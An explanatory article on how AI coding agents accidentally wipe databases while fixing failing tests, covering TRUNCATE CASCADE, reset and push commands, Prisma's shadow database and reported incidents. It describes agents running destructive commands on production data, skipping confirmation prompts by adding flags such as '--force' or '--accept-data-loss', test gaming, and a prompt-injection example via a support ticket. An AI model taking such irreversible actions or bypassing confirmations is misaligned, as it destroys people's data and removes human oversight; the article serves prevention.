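# How a Well-Meaning AI Assistant Can Destroy a Database While Fixing a Failing Test

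## What the assistant, the database and the failing test are

An AI coding assistant that can change a database may delete data people need while trying, in good faith, to make a failing test pass. It acts on a plausible but wrong assumption about what the tables contain, or about which database its commands reach, and empties a table or rebuilds the whole database from scratch. The test may well pass afterwards, but the deleted orders, accounts or messages are lost unless somebody kept a copy.

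This kind of damage is accidental harm, meaning that the agent causes it while trying to achieve the user's goal, with no attacker involved and no conflicting aim of its own. The belief behind it can be called the agent's theory of the schema, which is its working idea of what each table holds, which rows matter and which database it is working on. Such a deletion rarely looks odd during a programming session, because developers routinely delete test data with the same commands that would destroy a company's records.

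### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs commands for it and feeds the results back. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any operation the program will carry out at the model's request, such as opening a file or running a shell command.

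Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the cycle in its developer documentation. The model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, then replies with text, tool calls, or both. The program runs any tool calls and adds the results to the conversation, and the model reads them and chooses the next step. The loop ends only when the model replies without a tool call or reaches a limit the developer has set on turns or spending.

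Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the test suite and three tests fail. On the second, it opens the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix to the user in one line. Depending on the permission settings, the user may see no questions between the request and that report.

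Fixing failing tests suits coding agents well. Willison lists it among their typical jobs because success is clearly defined and reaching it takes tedious trial and error. Developers also train models for this work. OpenAI trained its coding model GPT‑5‑Codex on real-world programming tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) gives one purpose of this training as getting the model to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

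If a user or a rule refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries a different approach or explains that it could not proceed. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions, such as a user's warning about a particular database.

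How much an agent can break depends on its tools. With a shell, it can do anything its user could do by typing commands, as Willison points out, including opening a database. Other tools give it more direct access to a database. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, offers a connector based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking language models to outside services. One of the connector's tools lists the tables. Another, `execute_sql`, runs whatever the model writes in SQL, the language programs use to read and change databases. A third, `apply_migration`, changes the database's structure and records the change. Supabase asks models to use `execute_sql` only for queries that don't change the structure, but this is guidance to the model, and the tool accepts raw SQL.

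A developer can confine the connector to one project and to read-only queries by adding two parameters to the server's address. Supabase recommends both, and its dashboard can fill them in. Without them, the model can write to every project in the organisation. Supabase also tells developers in its setup guide never to connect the server to production data, the live data of real users. Later, in October 2026, Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) invited Supabase's customers, in *Operate with confidence*, to have their coding agents inspect production projects on a schedule, hourly for some checks, over a connection with the read-only parameter switched on. It is now normal for an agent to have a legitimate reason to read live data, and on that connector a single setting determines whether it can also change the data.

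### Tables, migrations and transactions

These databases are mostly relational, which means they keep data in tables. *Concepts*, from the manual for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. A customer table might have one row per customer and columns for name, address and joining date. Each table belongs to a database, and one server can run several databases at once.

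A database's schema is its structure, which consists of its tables, their columns and the links between them. The links are foreign keys, rules that a value in one table must match a row in another. PostgreSQL's *Foreign Keys* gives the example of a table of weather readings that refers to a table of cities. The database rejects a new reading for Berkeley with an error because the table of cities has no row for Berkeley.

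A program's schema changes as the program changes. A migration is a file of commands that takes a schema from one version to the next, for instance by adding a column for telephone numbers. Developers keep these files with the program's code and apply them in order, so that every copy of the database ends up with the same structure. A migration can also remove a column or a table, which deletes the data in it.

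A transaction is a group of commands that the database carries out together or not at all. The developer opens it with `BEGIN` and closes it with either `COMMIT`, which makes the changes permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which cancels them. If nobody types `BEGIN`, PostgreSQL treats each command as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, which PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* describes as autocommit mode. A lone command to delete every row is therefore final once it has finished, and a `ROLLBACK` on the next line cannot undo it. However, some client libraries, the software through which programs send commands to the database, issue `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` automatically, according to PostgreSQL's tutorial, so someone who reads only the SQL cannot always tell whether the changes can still be cancelled.

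### Which database a command reaches

A software team usually has more than one database. The production database holds the live data of real users. A staging database is a copy on which the team tries out a new version of the software before release. The test database holds nothing of value, and anyone may empty it. Many programmers also keep a development database for work in progress. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, gives every new application separate development, test and production environments by default. The programming publisher SitePoint describes the development database in such a set-up as a partial copy of the live data, and the test database as data that the system constantly reloads.

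These databases have the same tables with the same columns because the same program has to run against all of them, so a list of tables can't show which one the agent has opened. The connection string, a single line of text, determines which database is opened. In the PostgreSQL format described by Prisma, a maker of database tools, it can contain a user name, a password, the host (the machine to contact), a port number and the name of the database. Most of these parts are optional. The program usually reads the string, or its parts, from a settings file or an environment variable, so the agent and the user can run a command without looking at it.

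OpenStreetMap's *config/example.database.yml*, the settings template for the volunteer mapping project's website software, shows how little the settings for a test database and a production database can differ. It names the development database `openstreetmap`, the test database `osm_test` and the production database `osm`. The name is the only working setting that differs between the three entries, because the lines for user name, password and host are inactive. A warning above the test entry says that the standard `rake` command will erase that database and regenerate it from the development one, and that nobody should give it the same name as development or production.

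### How a test uses a database

An automated test is a short program that runs part of an application and compares the result with the one the developer specified. If the application stores things in a database, the test needs known data there before it starts. This data comes from fixtures, which are artificial, disposable rows created only for the test.

The reference page Ruby on Rails' *ActiveRecord::FixtureSet* gives an example in which a fixture file describes two websites, and the test passes if the table of websites has two rows. Before each test, Rails deletes the old fixtures from the test database and loads them again, so that every test starts from the same data. A complete run consists of loading the fixtures, running the code, comparing the result and cleaning up.

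Frameworks clean up after tests in different ways. Rails can run each test inside a transaction and roll it back at the end. Its documentation illustrates this with two tests. The first deletes every row in a table and confirms that the table is empty, and the second confirms that the rows are back. This requires a database that supports transactions, and the Rails documentation lists MyISAM, one of MySQL's storage formats, as an exception. Django, a Python framework, creates separate blank databases for its tests and destroys them at the end, whether the tests passed or failed. By default it names them by putting `test_` in front of the usual name. For one class of tests, it also empties all the tables after each test, as Django's *Advanced testing topics* explains.

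Deletion is thus a normal part of testing, and often the correct repair for a broken test. Suppose the count of websites comes back as three because an earlier run crashed before its clean-up and left a row behind. A competent programmer would clear the table and reload the fixtures. Now suppose the count comes back as 48,000 because somebody copied the production connection string into the test settings. The test fails with the same kind of message, a mismatched number, and the same repair would make it pass, but it would also delete the production data in that table.

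Human programmers face this hazard too. Linux Journal's *At the Forge*, a tutorial for Rails programmers, warned that anyone who tested all their code against the actual database would probably end up adding, changing and deleting data in it. Where the framework clears tables automatically, running the test suite once with the wrong settings is enough to clear them, even if nobody has written code to delete anything. The agent in Anthropic's example runs the test suite on its first turn.

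### Four sources of harm

An agent can destroy data for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. One reason is that a malicious user may order it to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls it misuse when a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.

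A harmful instruction can also come from a stranger instead of the user, through text the model reads while working. This is called prompt injection. In an example from Supabase, a customer files a support ticket containing an instruction to copy a sensitive table into the reply. When a support worker asks an assistant to show the ticket, the assistant follows the instruction using the worker's permissions. The attacker in this example wants to read data, but a ticket could also contain a command to delete it.

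A model could also have an aim of its own. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

Lastly, the system may make a mistake while acting for the user. Shah and colleagues use "mistake" to mean a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, when the system did not know that it would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend. In their example, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. An agent that empties the wrong table while trying to fix a test makes the same kind of mistake. Hostile users, planted instructions and models with hidden aims are separate subjects.

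This fourfold division differs slightly from the one in the DeepMind paper, which has no separate category for injected text. Its fourth category is instead structural risks, harms that arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues also stress that their categories overlap. They define mistakes but set them aside because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well where there is no adversary. But they are concerned with harm that affects humanity as a whole. A company losing its customer records is far less severe, so their confidence that engineering can prevent severe harm from mistakes has little bearing on how often agents delete the wrong table.

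An honest mistake must be distinguished most carefully from test gaming, where a model passes a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. The model might rewrite the test so that it cannot fail, or recognise the 48,000 rows as live data and delete them anyway because the count has to be two. Neither is an honest mistake. Shah and colleagues draw the line at whether the model acts "knowingly", a term they use broadly to include biases learned as a kind of instinct and harm that the model does not try to hide. By that standard, a model that knowingly destroys needed data has not made a mistake, even if it then reports the deletion frankly.

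The database log shows the same deletion whether or not the model made an honest mistake, so the session record is better evidence. An honest mistake is the natural reading if every file the model opened pointed to a disposable test database, but not if the model remarked that it was working on production and went ahead. The case is harder to judge if the production host name appeared in the output of an earlier command and the model neither mentioned it nor acted on it.

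## How one command removes more data than the model intended

Here is an invented example that uses real PostgreSQL commands and messages. An online shop keeps its records in three tables. `accounts` has a row for each customer, `orders` a row for each order and `invoices` a row for each invoice. Each order holds the number of the account that placed it, and each invoice holds the number of its order. The word `REFERENCES` creates those foreign keys:

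```sql
CREATE TABLE accounts (id bigint PRIMARY KEY, email text);
CREATE TABLE orders   (id bigint PRIMARY KEY,
                       account_id bigint REFERENCES accounts (id));
CREATE TABLE invoices (id bigint PRIMARY KEY,
                       order_id bigint REFERENCES orders (id));
```

A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The test's connection string points to the production database, where the `accounts` table holds the shop's 12,000 real customers. The test imports 100 accounts from a file into that table and expects to count 100 rows, but the count is 12,100. The agent finds that a seed file, a script that fills a new database with sample rows, writes to `accounts`. It concludes that the table holds sample data, assumes that the real customers are in a table called `users`, and mistakes the 12,000 extra rows for test data left over from earlier runs.

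Clearing out old fixtures is an ordinary repair, so the agent tries to empty the table:

```
TRUNCATE accounts;

ERROR:  cannot truncate a table referenced in a foreign key constraint
DETAIL:  Table "orders" references "accounts".
HINT:  Truncate table "orders" at the same time, or use TRUNCATE ... CASCADE.
```

`TRUNCATE` removes every row from a table. PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* describes its effect as that of a `DELETE` with no condition attached, only faster, because the database does not scan the rows. By default the command fails if any table outside it has a foreign key to the table it would empty, and here `orders` has one. The hint offers two ways forward, and the agent takes the second:

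```
TRUNCATE accounts CASCADE;

NOTICE:  truncate cascades to table "orders"
NOTICE:  truncate cascades to table "invoices"
TRUNCATE TABLE
```

The agent runs the test again. The test imports its 100 accounts into an empty table, counts 100 rows and passes.

| Table | Rows before | Rows after `CASCADE` | Rows after the test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accounts` | 12,100 | 0 | 100 |
| `orders` | 48,000 | 0 | 0 |
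| `invoices` | 31,000 | 0 | 0 |

The agent meant to remove 12,100 rows and removed 91,100. Of the rows it meant to remove, 12,000 were customer records in `accounts` that it had mistaken for old fixtures. `CASCADE` removed another 79,000 rows, 87 per cent of the total, from two tables whose contents the agent had never looked at. The test result doesn't reveal the loss, because the test would also have passed if the 12,000 rows had been old fixtures. All three tables still exist, so the shop's website will start normally but reject every customer who tries to log in.

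### What CASCADE adds

`CASCADE` empties every table that has a foreign key to the named table, then every table that has a foreign key to one of those, and so on until there are no more. It empties whole tables, regardless of which rows refer to which. If some of the shop's 48,000 orders had come from guests without an account, `CASCADE` would have removed those orders too, because they are in the same table.

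The hint listed only `orders`, although `CASCADE` also emptied `invoices`. Makarov (2011), a PostgreSQL user, reported the same problem in *BUG #6048*. He created three tables linked in a chain like the shop's and tried to truncate the first. The error listed only the second table, but with `CASCADE` the command emptied all three. Makarov called the message misleading and pointed out that PostgreSQL lists every affected table when somebody tries to drop a group of tables. Robert Haas, a PostgreSQL developer, thought the case was fairly unusual and was reluctant to spend time on it, though he said patches were welcome. Makarov then showed that the error also lists only one table when two tables both refer directly to the first.

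The same error and hint still appear in PostgreSQL 17.0. *BUG #18665* reports them from a database with two tables called `child` in separate namespaces. The message omits the namespace, so a reader can't tell which table is involved. In Database.Guide's tutorial *How to Truncate Tables with Foreign Key Relationships in PostgreSQL*, a superpowers table and a sidekicks table both refer to a table of cartoon characters. The hint mentions only the superpowers table, but `CASCADE` empties the sidekicks table as well.

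The error hint for `TRUNCATE` has included `CASCADE` since the change that introduced the option, *Add CASCADE option to TRUNCATE* (Wieland, 2006). The manual warns readers to be "very careful when using this option" because they might lose data they did not intend to lose, but the hint does not include this warning.

PostgreSQL also gives the same error whether or not `orders` contains any rows, because it rejects a plain `TRUNCATE` whenever the foreign key exists. Checking for rows would require scanning the table, which, according to PostgreSQL's manual, is exactly what the command is meant to avoid. A developer with a fresh test database and an empty `orders` table would therefore get the same error as the agent, and adding `CASCADE` would do no harm there.

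In the shop's database, `DELETE FROM accounts` would have failed with an error giving the number of a customer who had placed an order, but if `orders` had been empty, it would have succeeded. Alexey Klyukin, who replied to Makarov's report, posted the output of a failed `DELETE`, which includes the key of a row that another table still refers to. He also suggested typing `\d` and the table's name after such an error to list all the tables that refer to it. For `accounts`, that list would include `orders`, but the agent would have had to run `\d orders` as well to find `invoices`.

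Klyukin was also surprised that `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` overrides `ON DELETE RESTRICT`, a foreign key rule that forbids deleting a row while another row refers to it. Both foreign keys in Makarov's first example had this rule, and `CASCADE` emptied the tables anyway. `TRUNCATE` also doesn't set off `ON DELETE` triggers, which are programs the database runs at each deletion. If the shop relied on such a trigger to copy deleted customers into an archive, none of the 12,000 would be copied.

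### Why a transaction is only a partial remedy

The notice about `invoices` reached the agent too late to matter. PostgreSQL can undo a `TRUNCATE` inside an open transaction, but the agent had not opened one, so the deletion was already permanent. It could have rehearsed the command first:

```sql
BEGIN;
TRUNCATE accounts CASCADE;
ROLLBACK;
```

This prints the same two notices and leaves every row in place. The agent has to send all three lines over one connection. If it runs each line as a separate shell command, each command opens a new connection, and the `BEGIN` has no effect on the `TRUNCATE`. The notices don't include row counts, so the agent would still have to count the orders and invoices to learn how many rows the `TRUNCATE` would delete.

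But a rehearsal can't show the agent whether the test will pass. PostgreSQL takes an exclusive lock on every table that `TRUNCATE` empties, which blocks all other use of those tables until the transaction ends. A test program normally opens its own connection, so it would have to wait, and so would the shop's website. The agent therefore has to make the deletion permanent before it can see the test pass.

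### Reset and push commands

An agent can cause the same loss without typing `TRUNCATE` by running a command in a migration tool. A well-known example is `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the whole database so that a developer can start again from the migration files. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls it historically the worst offender among the commands that cause agents to lose data. His post, on Prisma's own blog, promotes the new version of its tool and gives no count of incidents to support the ranking. He concedes that older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever the database got into a state they could not manage.

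One such state is drift, a difference between the schema recorded in the code and the schema of the live database. Suppose a colleague adds a column to the live database by hand and never writes a migration for it. The migration files no longer match the database, and the tool can't determine which schema the next migration should start from. For years, Prisma responded by warning that it needed to reset the database and that all data would be lost, and the developer could agree by typing `y`.

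Other frameworks have similar commands. The *prevent database wipe* page for cc-safe-setup, a hobbyist tool that intercepts such commands, lists `rails db:reset`, Django's `flush` and Laravel's `migrate:fresh`, among others. These commands are useful on a test database, where a reset clears up almost any confusion in a few seconds.

This also makes a reset attractive when the confusion has nothing to do with the database. A user of the code editor Cursor posted one such session under the title *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*. The agent got a 409 error, the web's code for a conflict, and treated it as a schema fault that called for a reset. When challenged, it wrote that the migration file was fine and that the program had passed plain text to fields that expected a special type of identifier. The agent's later explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but if its second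 diagnosis was right, the bug needed a small change to the code, and the reset would have deleted every row in the user's database.

The push commands `prisma db push` and `drizzle-kit push` compare the database with the schema in the code and alter the database to match. If the database has a table or column that the code lacks, the command removes it along with its data. An agent that pushes the schema from an old copy of the code could therefore delete tables added to a live database since that copy was made.

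Prisma's *Prototyping your schema* recommends `db push` for quick local experiments, where the developer cares about the end state and not the steps to reach it. The command offers no preview of its changes, and if it detects potential data loss, the developer can only accept the loss or stop the process. Madden thinks such commands look to an agent like a good way to update a running production database, since they complete exactly the agent's task in one line.

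Ordinary migration files are slower but carry a similar risk, because most tools simply run the SQL in them from top to bottom. SAM, a bot that keeps a journal of a codebase maintained by AI agents, recorded a case in which an agent needed to add two columns to a table of projects in SQLite, which can add columns directly. The agent instead used a method meant for harder changes, which creates a new table, copies the rows across, drops the old table and renames the new one. The change broke production.

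### Errors that contain their own override

Reset and push commands can display a warning and wait for an answer when a person runs them at a terminal. An agent usually runs commands non-interactively, so the tool stops with an error that includes instructions for skipping the confirmation. Madden quotes two of these errors. One includes a recommendation to add `--force` when nobody is there to answer, and the other lists `--accept-data-loss` as a way to bypass the warnings.

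The agent can therefore make a decision meant for a person by adding a flag to its command. It receives the error as the result of its last tool call, in the same form as any other error, and following the remedy in an error message is usually right. If a program fails because a package is missing and the error includes the command to install it, running that command is the sensible next step. Here, the step that looks sensible is to run the same command again with `--force` on the end, which then succeeds. Madden attributes this behaviour to the agent's goal, which he takes to be a "green exit code", the signal that a command finished without an error.

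Madden's explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it and gives too little weight to what the agent believes. A warning about data loss is equally true of a test database, where the command is meant to delete the data. An agent convinced that it is working on a test database can therefore understand the warning and still reasonably add the flag. It would need evidence that the database is live, such as a host name or an unexpectedly large number of rows, to change its mind. The two lines Madden quotes contain no such evidence, so the agent would have to notice it elsewhere in the output or investigate. `TRUNCATE` has the same weakness because its hint is identical for an empty table and a full one.

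The flags are also broad. Prisma's *push* defines `--accept-data-loss` as "Ignore data loss warnings". A developer or agent who adds it agrees in advance to whatever the command deletes.

In one example from Madden, a user asked Claude Code to change a single field in a schema. After encountering a warning, the agent took increasingly drastic steps and eventually dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file, `.env`, pointed to the production database, and nothing in the tool checked for this. The case is issue 36183 in Claude Code's public GitHub issue tracker. Madden's summary is only a few lines long and omits the sequence of commands and what the agent wrote about the database before running them. His account fits either an honest mistake or an agent that noticed the production address and carried on.

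The evidence for a forced push on a live database is weaker. It comes from *When AI Agents Go Wrong* (2026), an article of second-hand cases that The Daily Perspective generated with AI under the name of an invented journalist. According to the article, a Claude Code agent ran `drizzle-kit push` with the force flag against a production PostgreSQL database on 19 February 2026. The command wiped every table, deleting months of trading data, research results, competition history and user data. The article also mentions an agent that ran `prisma migrate reset` with force after the user had explicitly told it not to let the current database be overwritten.

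The forced push in the February case wiped every table, which is odd because a forced push removes only what differs from the schema in the code. The code must have lacked those tables or defined them very differently, perhaps because it belonged to another project or branch. The article does not explain which, so the case shows at most that an agent used a development command on live data. It remains unclear what the agent thought the command would do.

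### The shadow database

Some versions of Prisma can also wipe a database with no warning to override. To plan a migration, versions before 8 first have to work out what structure the existing migration files produce. Prisma opens a second, disposable database called the shadow database, wipes it, runs all the migrations in order and inspects the resulting structure. It then compares this structure with the schema in the code and writes SQL for the difference.

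Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. But many hosting companies don't let customers' programs create databases, so the developer has to set one up by hand and give Prisma its connection string. At the start of every run, Prisma wipes whatever database that string points to, without a confirmation prompt. Its documentation warns developers never to use the same connection string for the shadow database and the real one.

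In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a customer of the hosting company Railway, describes how running `prisma migrate diff` dropped a production database. azarapersi had run the command to compare the migration files with the schema in the code, but it included the production database's address after the option `--shadow-database-url`, where Prisma expects the address of a disposable database.

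Programmers use "diff" to mean a comparison, which normally changes nothing. Before the command ran, azarapersi's production database was healthy, with 66 migrations applied. Afterwards it had no tables. Several other Railway customers have reported similar problems. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) reports losing a production database to the same command on 22 May 2026. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps asked for help recovering a task history that a department needed for its reports. azarapersi attributed the wrong address to a personal slip and did not blame an agent, so people can make this mistake too. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent made the same error on a Supabase database in July 2026 and dropped 22 tables.

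The damage can be hard to see afterwards. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim found all 37 tables in place with the correct structure, because Prisma had dropped them and rebuilt them from the migration files. Listing the tables would not have revealed the data loss.

PostgreSQL's activity statistics can be misleading in the same way, because the count of deleted rows restarts when someone drops a table and recreates it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the company's account of losing its own data to an agent, describes looking for the cause in these statistics. The count was close to zero for every table, which seems to rule out a deletion but was a clue that the tables had been dropped and recreated.

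### Prisma's redesign and its limit

Madden's post describes Prisma's response. Version 6.5 stopped offering to reset the database. Version 6.15 tries to detect AI agents and blocks them from running the most destructive commands until a human explicitly consents. This restores the confirmation question that a non-interactive run had skipped, but only for agents that Prisma detects. Madden considers these measures insufficient because he wants a tool in which nobody can start the catastrophic action.

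That is the aim of version 8, which he presented on 30 July 2026. It has no reset command and no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two versions of a written record of the schema, which Madden calls a contract, so it doesn't need to connect to any database. Its error messages give steps for planning the missing migration, whereas earlier ones ended by suggesting a reset.

The successor to push is `db update`, which stops whenever a change would destroy data. In a non-interactive run, it returns a list of the destructive operations. An agent can still accept them by adding `-y`, but the flag covers only the listed operations, such as dropping one particular column, and there is no stronger flag. This should help an agent that would recognise its mistake when it saw the list. It does little for an agent that mistakes `orders` for test data, because that agent would read that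 the command is about to drop `orders` and agree. Madden also argues that anyone who wanted to empty the database would first have to empty the contract, where reviewers could see the change. That protects the data only if someone reviews the contract before the update runs, and an agent may edit the contract and start the update within a minute.

Version 8 checks migrations more strictly too. For example, a step that adds a telephone column checks that the column is missing before it runs and that it exists afterwards. Each step also has a label, so a team can set its automatic checks to stop any migration that contains a step labelled "destructive". While an application is running, Prisma can reject a `DELETE` that has no condition before it reaches the database.

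Each database also has a marker that records which version of the contract it satisfies. A migration specifies the version it starts from and will not run on a database at any other version. Madden claims that this stops a migration sent to the wrong connection string, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. Just after a release, a team's staging and production databases will normally be at the same version, so a migration that starts from that version will run on either.

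Ruby on Rails took a more direct approach to this problem. *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a post on its discussion forum, explains Richard Schneeman's design, which stores the name of the environment in a small table inside the database. Before any tests run, Rails reads that name and stops if it is on a protected list. Some developers disliked having an extra table in their databases, but the name identifies the database in a way that a version number can't. With that check in place, the shop's test would have stopped before it imported any accounts, and the agent would have had an error about a production database to work from.

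Madden acknowledges that no migration tool can stop a process with the production credentials from opening its own connection and running whatever it wants. The agent in the shop did this when it sent `TRUNCATE` straight to PostgreSQL. Madden adds that version 8 will at least report changes made outside the tool, because the database will no longer match its recorded signature. But he describes the contract as a record of tables, fields and indexes. An empty `accounts` table has the same fields as a full one, so this check would probably miss the shop's data loss.

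Prisma plans to keep the password away from the agent. Madden announces the Prisma Migration Runner, a service that would run migrations on request for databases that Prisma hosts. It could try a migration on a copy of the production database first, or back up the real one immediately before running the migration there. The agent would have a token for requesting migrations instead of a connection string it could misuse. In July 2026 the service was still "coming soon".

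Prisma is describing its own product, and Madden gives no figures on whether fewer people have lost data since version 6.15. He also blames these losses on tools rather than agents, a view that suits a company with a new tool to offer. The posts from Railway's customers give this view some support, since at least one person wiped a production database with the old design and no agent involved. It fits the shop less well, because the agent there misjudged what `accounts` contained before it typed any command. Even if `TRUNCATE` had no `CASCADE` option, the agent could still have emptied all three tables by listing them in one command, which is the other suggestion in PostgreSQL's hint.

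## How a model comes to a wrong theory of the schema

The agent in the shop made its mistake before it typed `TRUNCATE`, when it assumed from a seed file that 12,000 customers were old fixtures. Agents often infer what a database looks like from the project's files instead of checking the database itself. explain-analyze's *What AI Gets Wrong About Your Database*, a practitioner's catalogue of such errors, reports that an assistant typically bases its first query on the user's question, the table names in the conversation and patterns from training. The assistant consults the catalog, the database's own list of its tables and columns, only later, often because a syntax error prompts it to. A command that runs without an error doesn't prompt that check. The article gives no figures for how often this happens.

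### Where the files and the database disagree

Table and column names are least reliable in old databases. The article's examples include a main orders table called `tmp_orders` and a column called `old_price` that holds the current price. An agent could sensibly infer from these names that the orders are temporary and the price is out of date, but both inferences would be wrong. An agent looking for leftover tables to delete would probably start with `tmp_orders`.

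Many programs also describe each table in a model class, a piece of code that lets programmers handle rows as objects (unrelated to language models). The class can become outdated when the database changes. It may omit a trigger that alters each row after the program saves it, or treat a column as ordinary when the database calculates its values.

A seed file shows that somebody once wrote a script to put sample rows into a table, but not what rows have been added since. The shop's program uses an `accounts` table wherever it runs, and that table holds sample accounts on a developer's laptop and customer accounts in production.

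The migrations folder and the live database can drift apart in either direction, but the folder looks authoritative because the whole team builds its databases from it. An agent that trusts the folder may assume that a table a colleague added by hand is left over from earlier work. If nobody ran the latest migration on the live database, the code expects a column that isn't there. The test then fails, and the agent may conclude that the database is broken when it is only one migration behind. Rebuilding the database from the folder fixes both mismatches but deletes the data, so an agent misled by drift tends to reset the database.

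Settings files can mislead an agent in two ways. A project often has several, and a value set in the terminal can override them, so the agent may read a test address in one file while its commands use a production address from somewhere else. Or the file may contain the wrong address, as it did in Madden's case of the 87 dropped tables.

An error message shows where a program stopped, which may be far from the fault. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Forty-five of the bug reports showed where in the project's code the crash happened. The faulty code was in the same place in only 13 of those cases, and in a different component of the system in 26.

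### What a complete schema leaves out

Even if the agent had read the entire schema of the live database, with no drift, it wouldn't have learned whether the rows were real. A fixture has to satisfy the same column types and foreign keys as a customer record, or the test would be useless.

The schema doesn't settle what the values mean either. explain-analyze describes databases in which a status of 1 means "active" in one table and "pending" in another. An empty value may mean that something has not happened yet, that the question doesn't apply, or that an old migration lost the data. Three teams may each have a different rule for which customers count as active, and the database may not contain any of those rules.

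Live tables also contain artificial rows. In one of the article's examples, the coding assistant Copilot ranked customers by revenue and put a test record first, because the record's total of $99,999 was larger than any real customer's. The shop's agent made the opposite mistake and took real rows for artificial ones. Some artificial rows are also necessary. A database may use user 0 to represent every anonymous visitor, and an agent clearing out junk could easily delete that row.

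Some links between tables are missing from the schema. A column called `resource_id` may hold an order's ID in one row and an invoice's ID in the next, with the type stored in another column. The database can't enforce this link with a foreign key. An agent that listed every foreign key to `orders` before emptying it would miss these rows, and `CASCADE` would leave them pointing at orders that no longer exist.

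explain-analyze recommends declaring the foreign keys that are missing and adding a comment to each column to explain its values. This would help an agent that misreads a status code. It would not have saved the shop, because comments are part of the schema. A comment on `accounts` that reads "one row per customer" would normally come from a migration file, and the same file would put it in the test database as well. The agent can find out which database it has opened only from the connection or from the rows.

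### Why the passing test confirms nothing

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. The agent takes the odds it gave before seeing the evidence, then multiplies them by the ratio of two probabilities, the chance of that evidence under one theory and its chance under the other:

```
new odds = old odds × P(evidence if fixtures) / P(evidence if customers)
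```

In the shop, the 12,000 extra rows could be test fixtures or customer records. Suppose the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that they are fixtures, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then empties the table, reruns the test and sees it pass.

The test was bound to pass whether the rows were fixtures or customers, because it imported 100 accounts into an empty table and counted 100. The probability of a pass is 1 in either case, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. The pass shows that the table was empty when the import began, which the agent already knew.

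A useful query is one to which the two theories predict different answers. Suppose `accounts` also has a column, `created_at`, with the date on which each row was created. The agent could count the accounts for each day:

```sql
SELECT created_at::date AS day, count(*)
FROM accounts
GROUP BY day
ORDER BY day;
```

The result is about eleven new accounts a day for three years, and then a batch of 100 today. Today's batch is the test's own import, so leftover fixtures from earlier runs should also have come in batches of 100. Steady growth over three years has a probability of perhaps 0.01 if the rows are fixtures and 0.9 if they are customers.

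| Evidence | Probability if fixtures | Probability if customers | Odds for fixtures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| The test passes after the deletion | 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| Creation dates spread over three years | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1 (about 9%) |

The probabilities are invented, and the answer depends on them. The 0.9 allows for a shop that moved its customers from an older system all at once, which could have given them all the same date. The 0.01 allows for a fixture script that makes up realistic dates. If the project were known to use such scripts, 0.3 might be fairer than 0.01, and the odds would only fall to 3 to 1.

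The agent could then count the different email addresses in the table. The test imports the same file of 100 accounts every time, so leftovers from earlier runs would repeat the same 100 addresses. The count should be about 100 if the rows are leftovers and about 12,000 if they are customers.

The starting odds are also suspect. A project with real customers is about as likely to have a seed file for `accounts` as a project with no customers, so the seed file should hardly have changed the agent's estimate. Odds as high as 9 to 1 make sense only if the agent already had good reason to think it was working on a test database.

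Language models don't reliably look for evidence that could prove them wrong. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models had to work out a hidden rule by proposing sets of three items and learning whether each set fit. In one illustrative run, the model proposes only sets that fit its current guess, and it keeps the wrong guess. Rerunning the shop's test is a similar check, since the agent expects it to pass and it does. Training seems able to reduce this habit, because fine-tuned models showed less of it on a second task.

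### How well models read large schemas

Researchers usually measure how well a model understands a database by asking it questions in plain English and checking whether the SQL it writes returns the right answer. Models do very well on the older academic tests. Spider 2.0, a newer benchmark, uses databases more like those of real companies. *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases* (2026) reports that databases in such benchmarks average around a thousand columns, often with machine-generated names and tens of pages of documentation.

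In February 2026, *APEX-SQL* (2026) reported 53.0 per cent on one part of that benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, better than the other agent systems it compared. Its agent forms hypotheses about which columns matter and checks them against the real data before writing the query, because a model that sees only the schema has to guess. By June, Kim and Khoeurn (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, reported 94.15 per cent on the benchmark's 547 tasks, using Gemini 3 Pro. Their agent works from a curated layer of definitions instead of the raw tables, and an ordinary program turns its requests into SQL.

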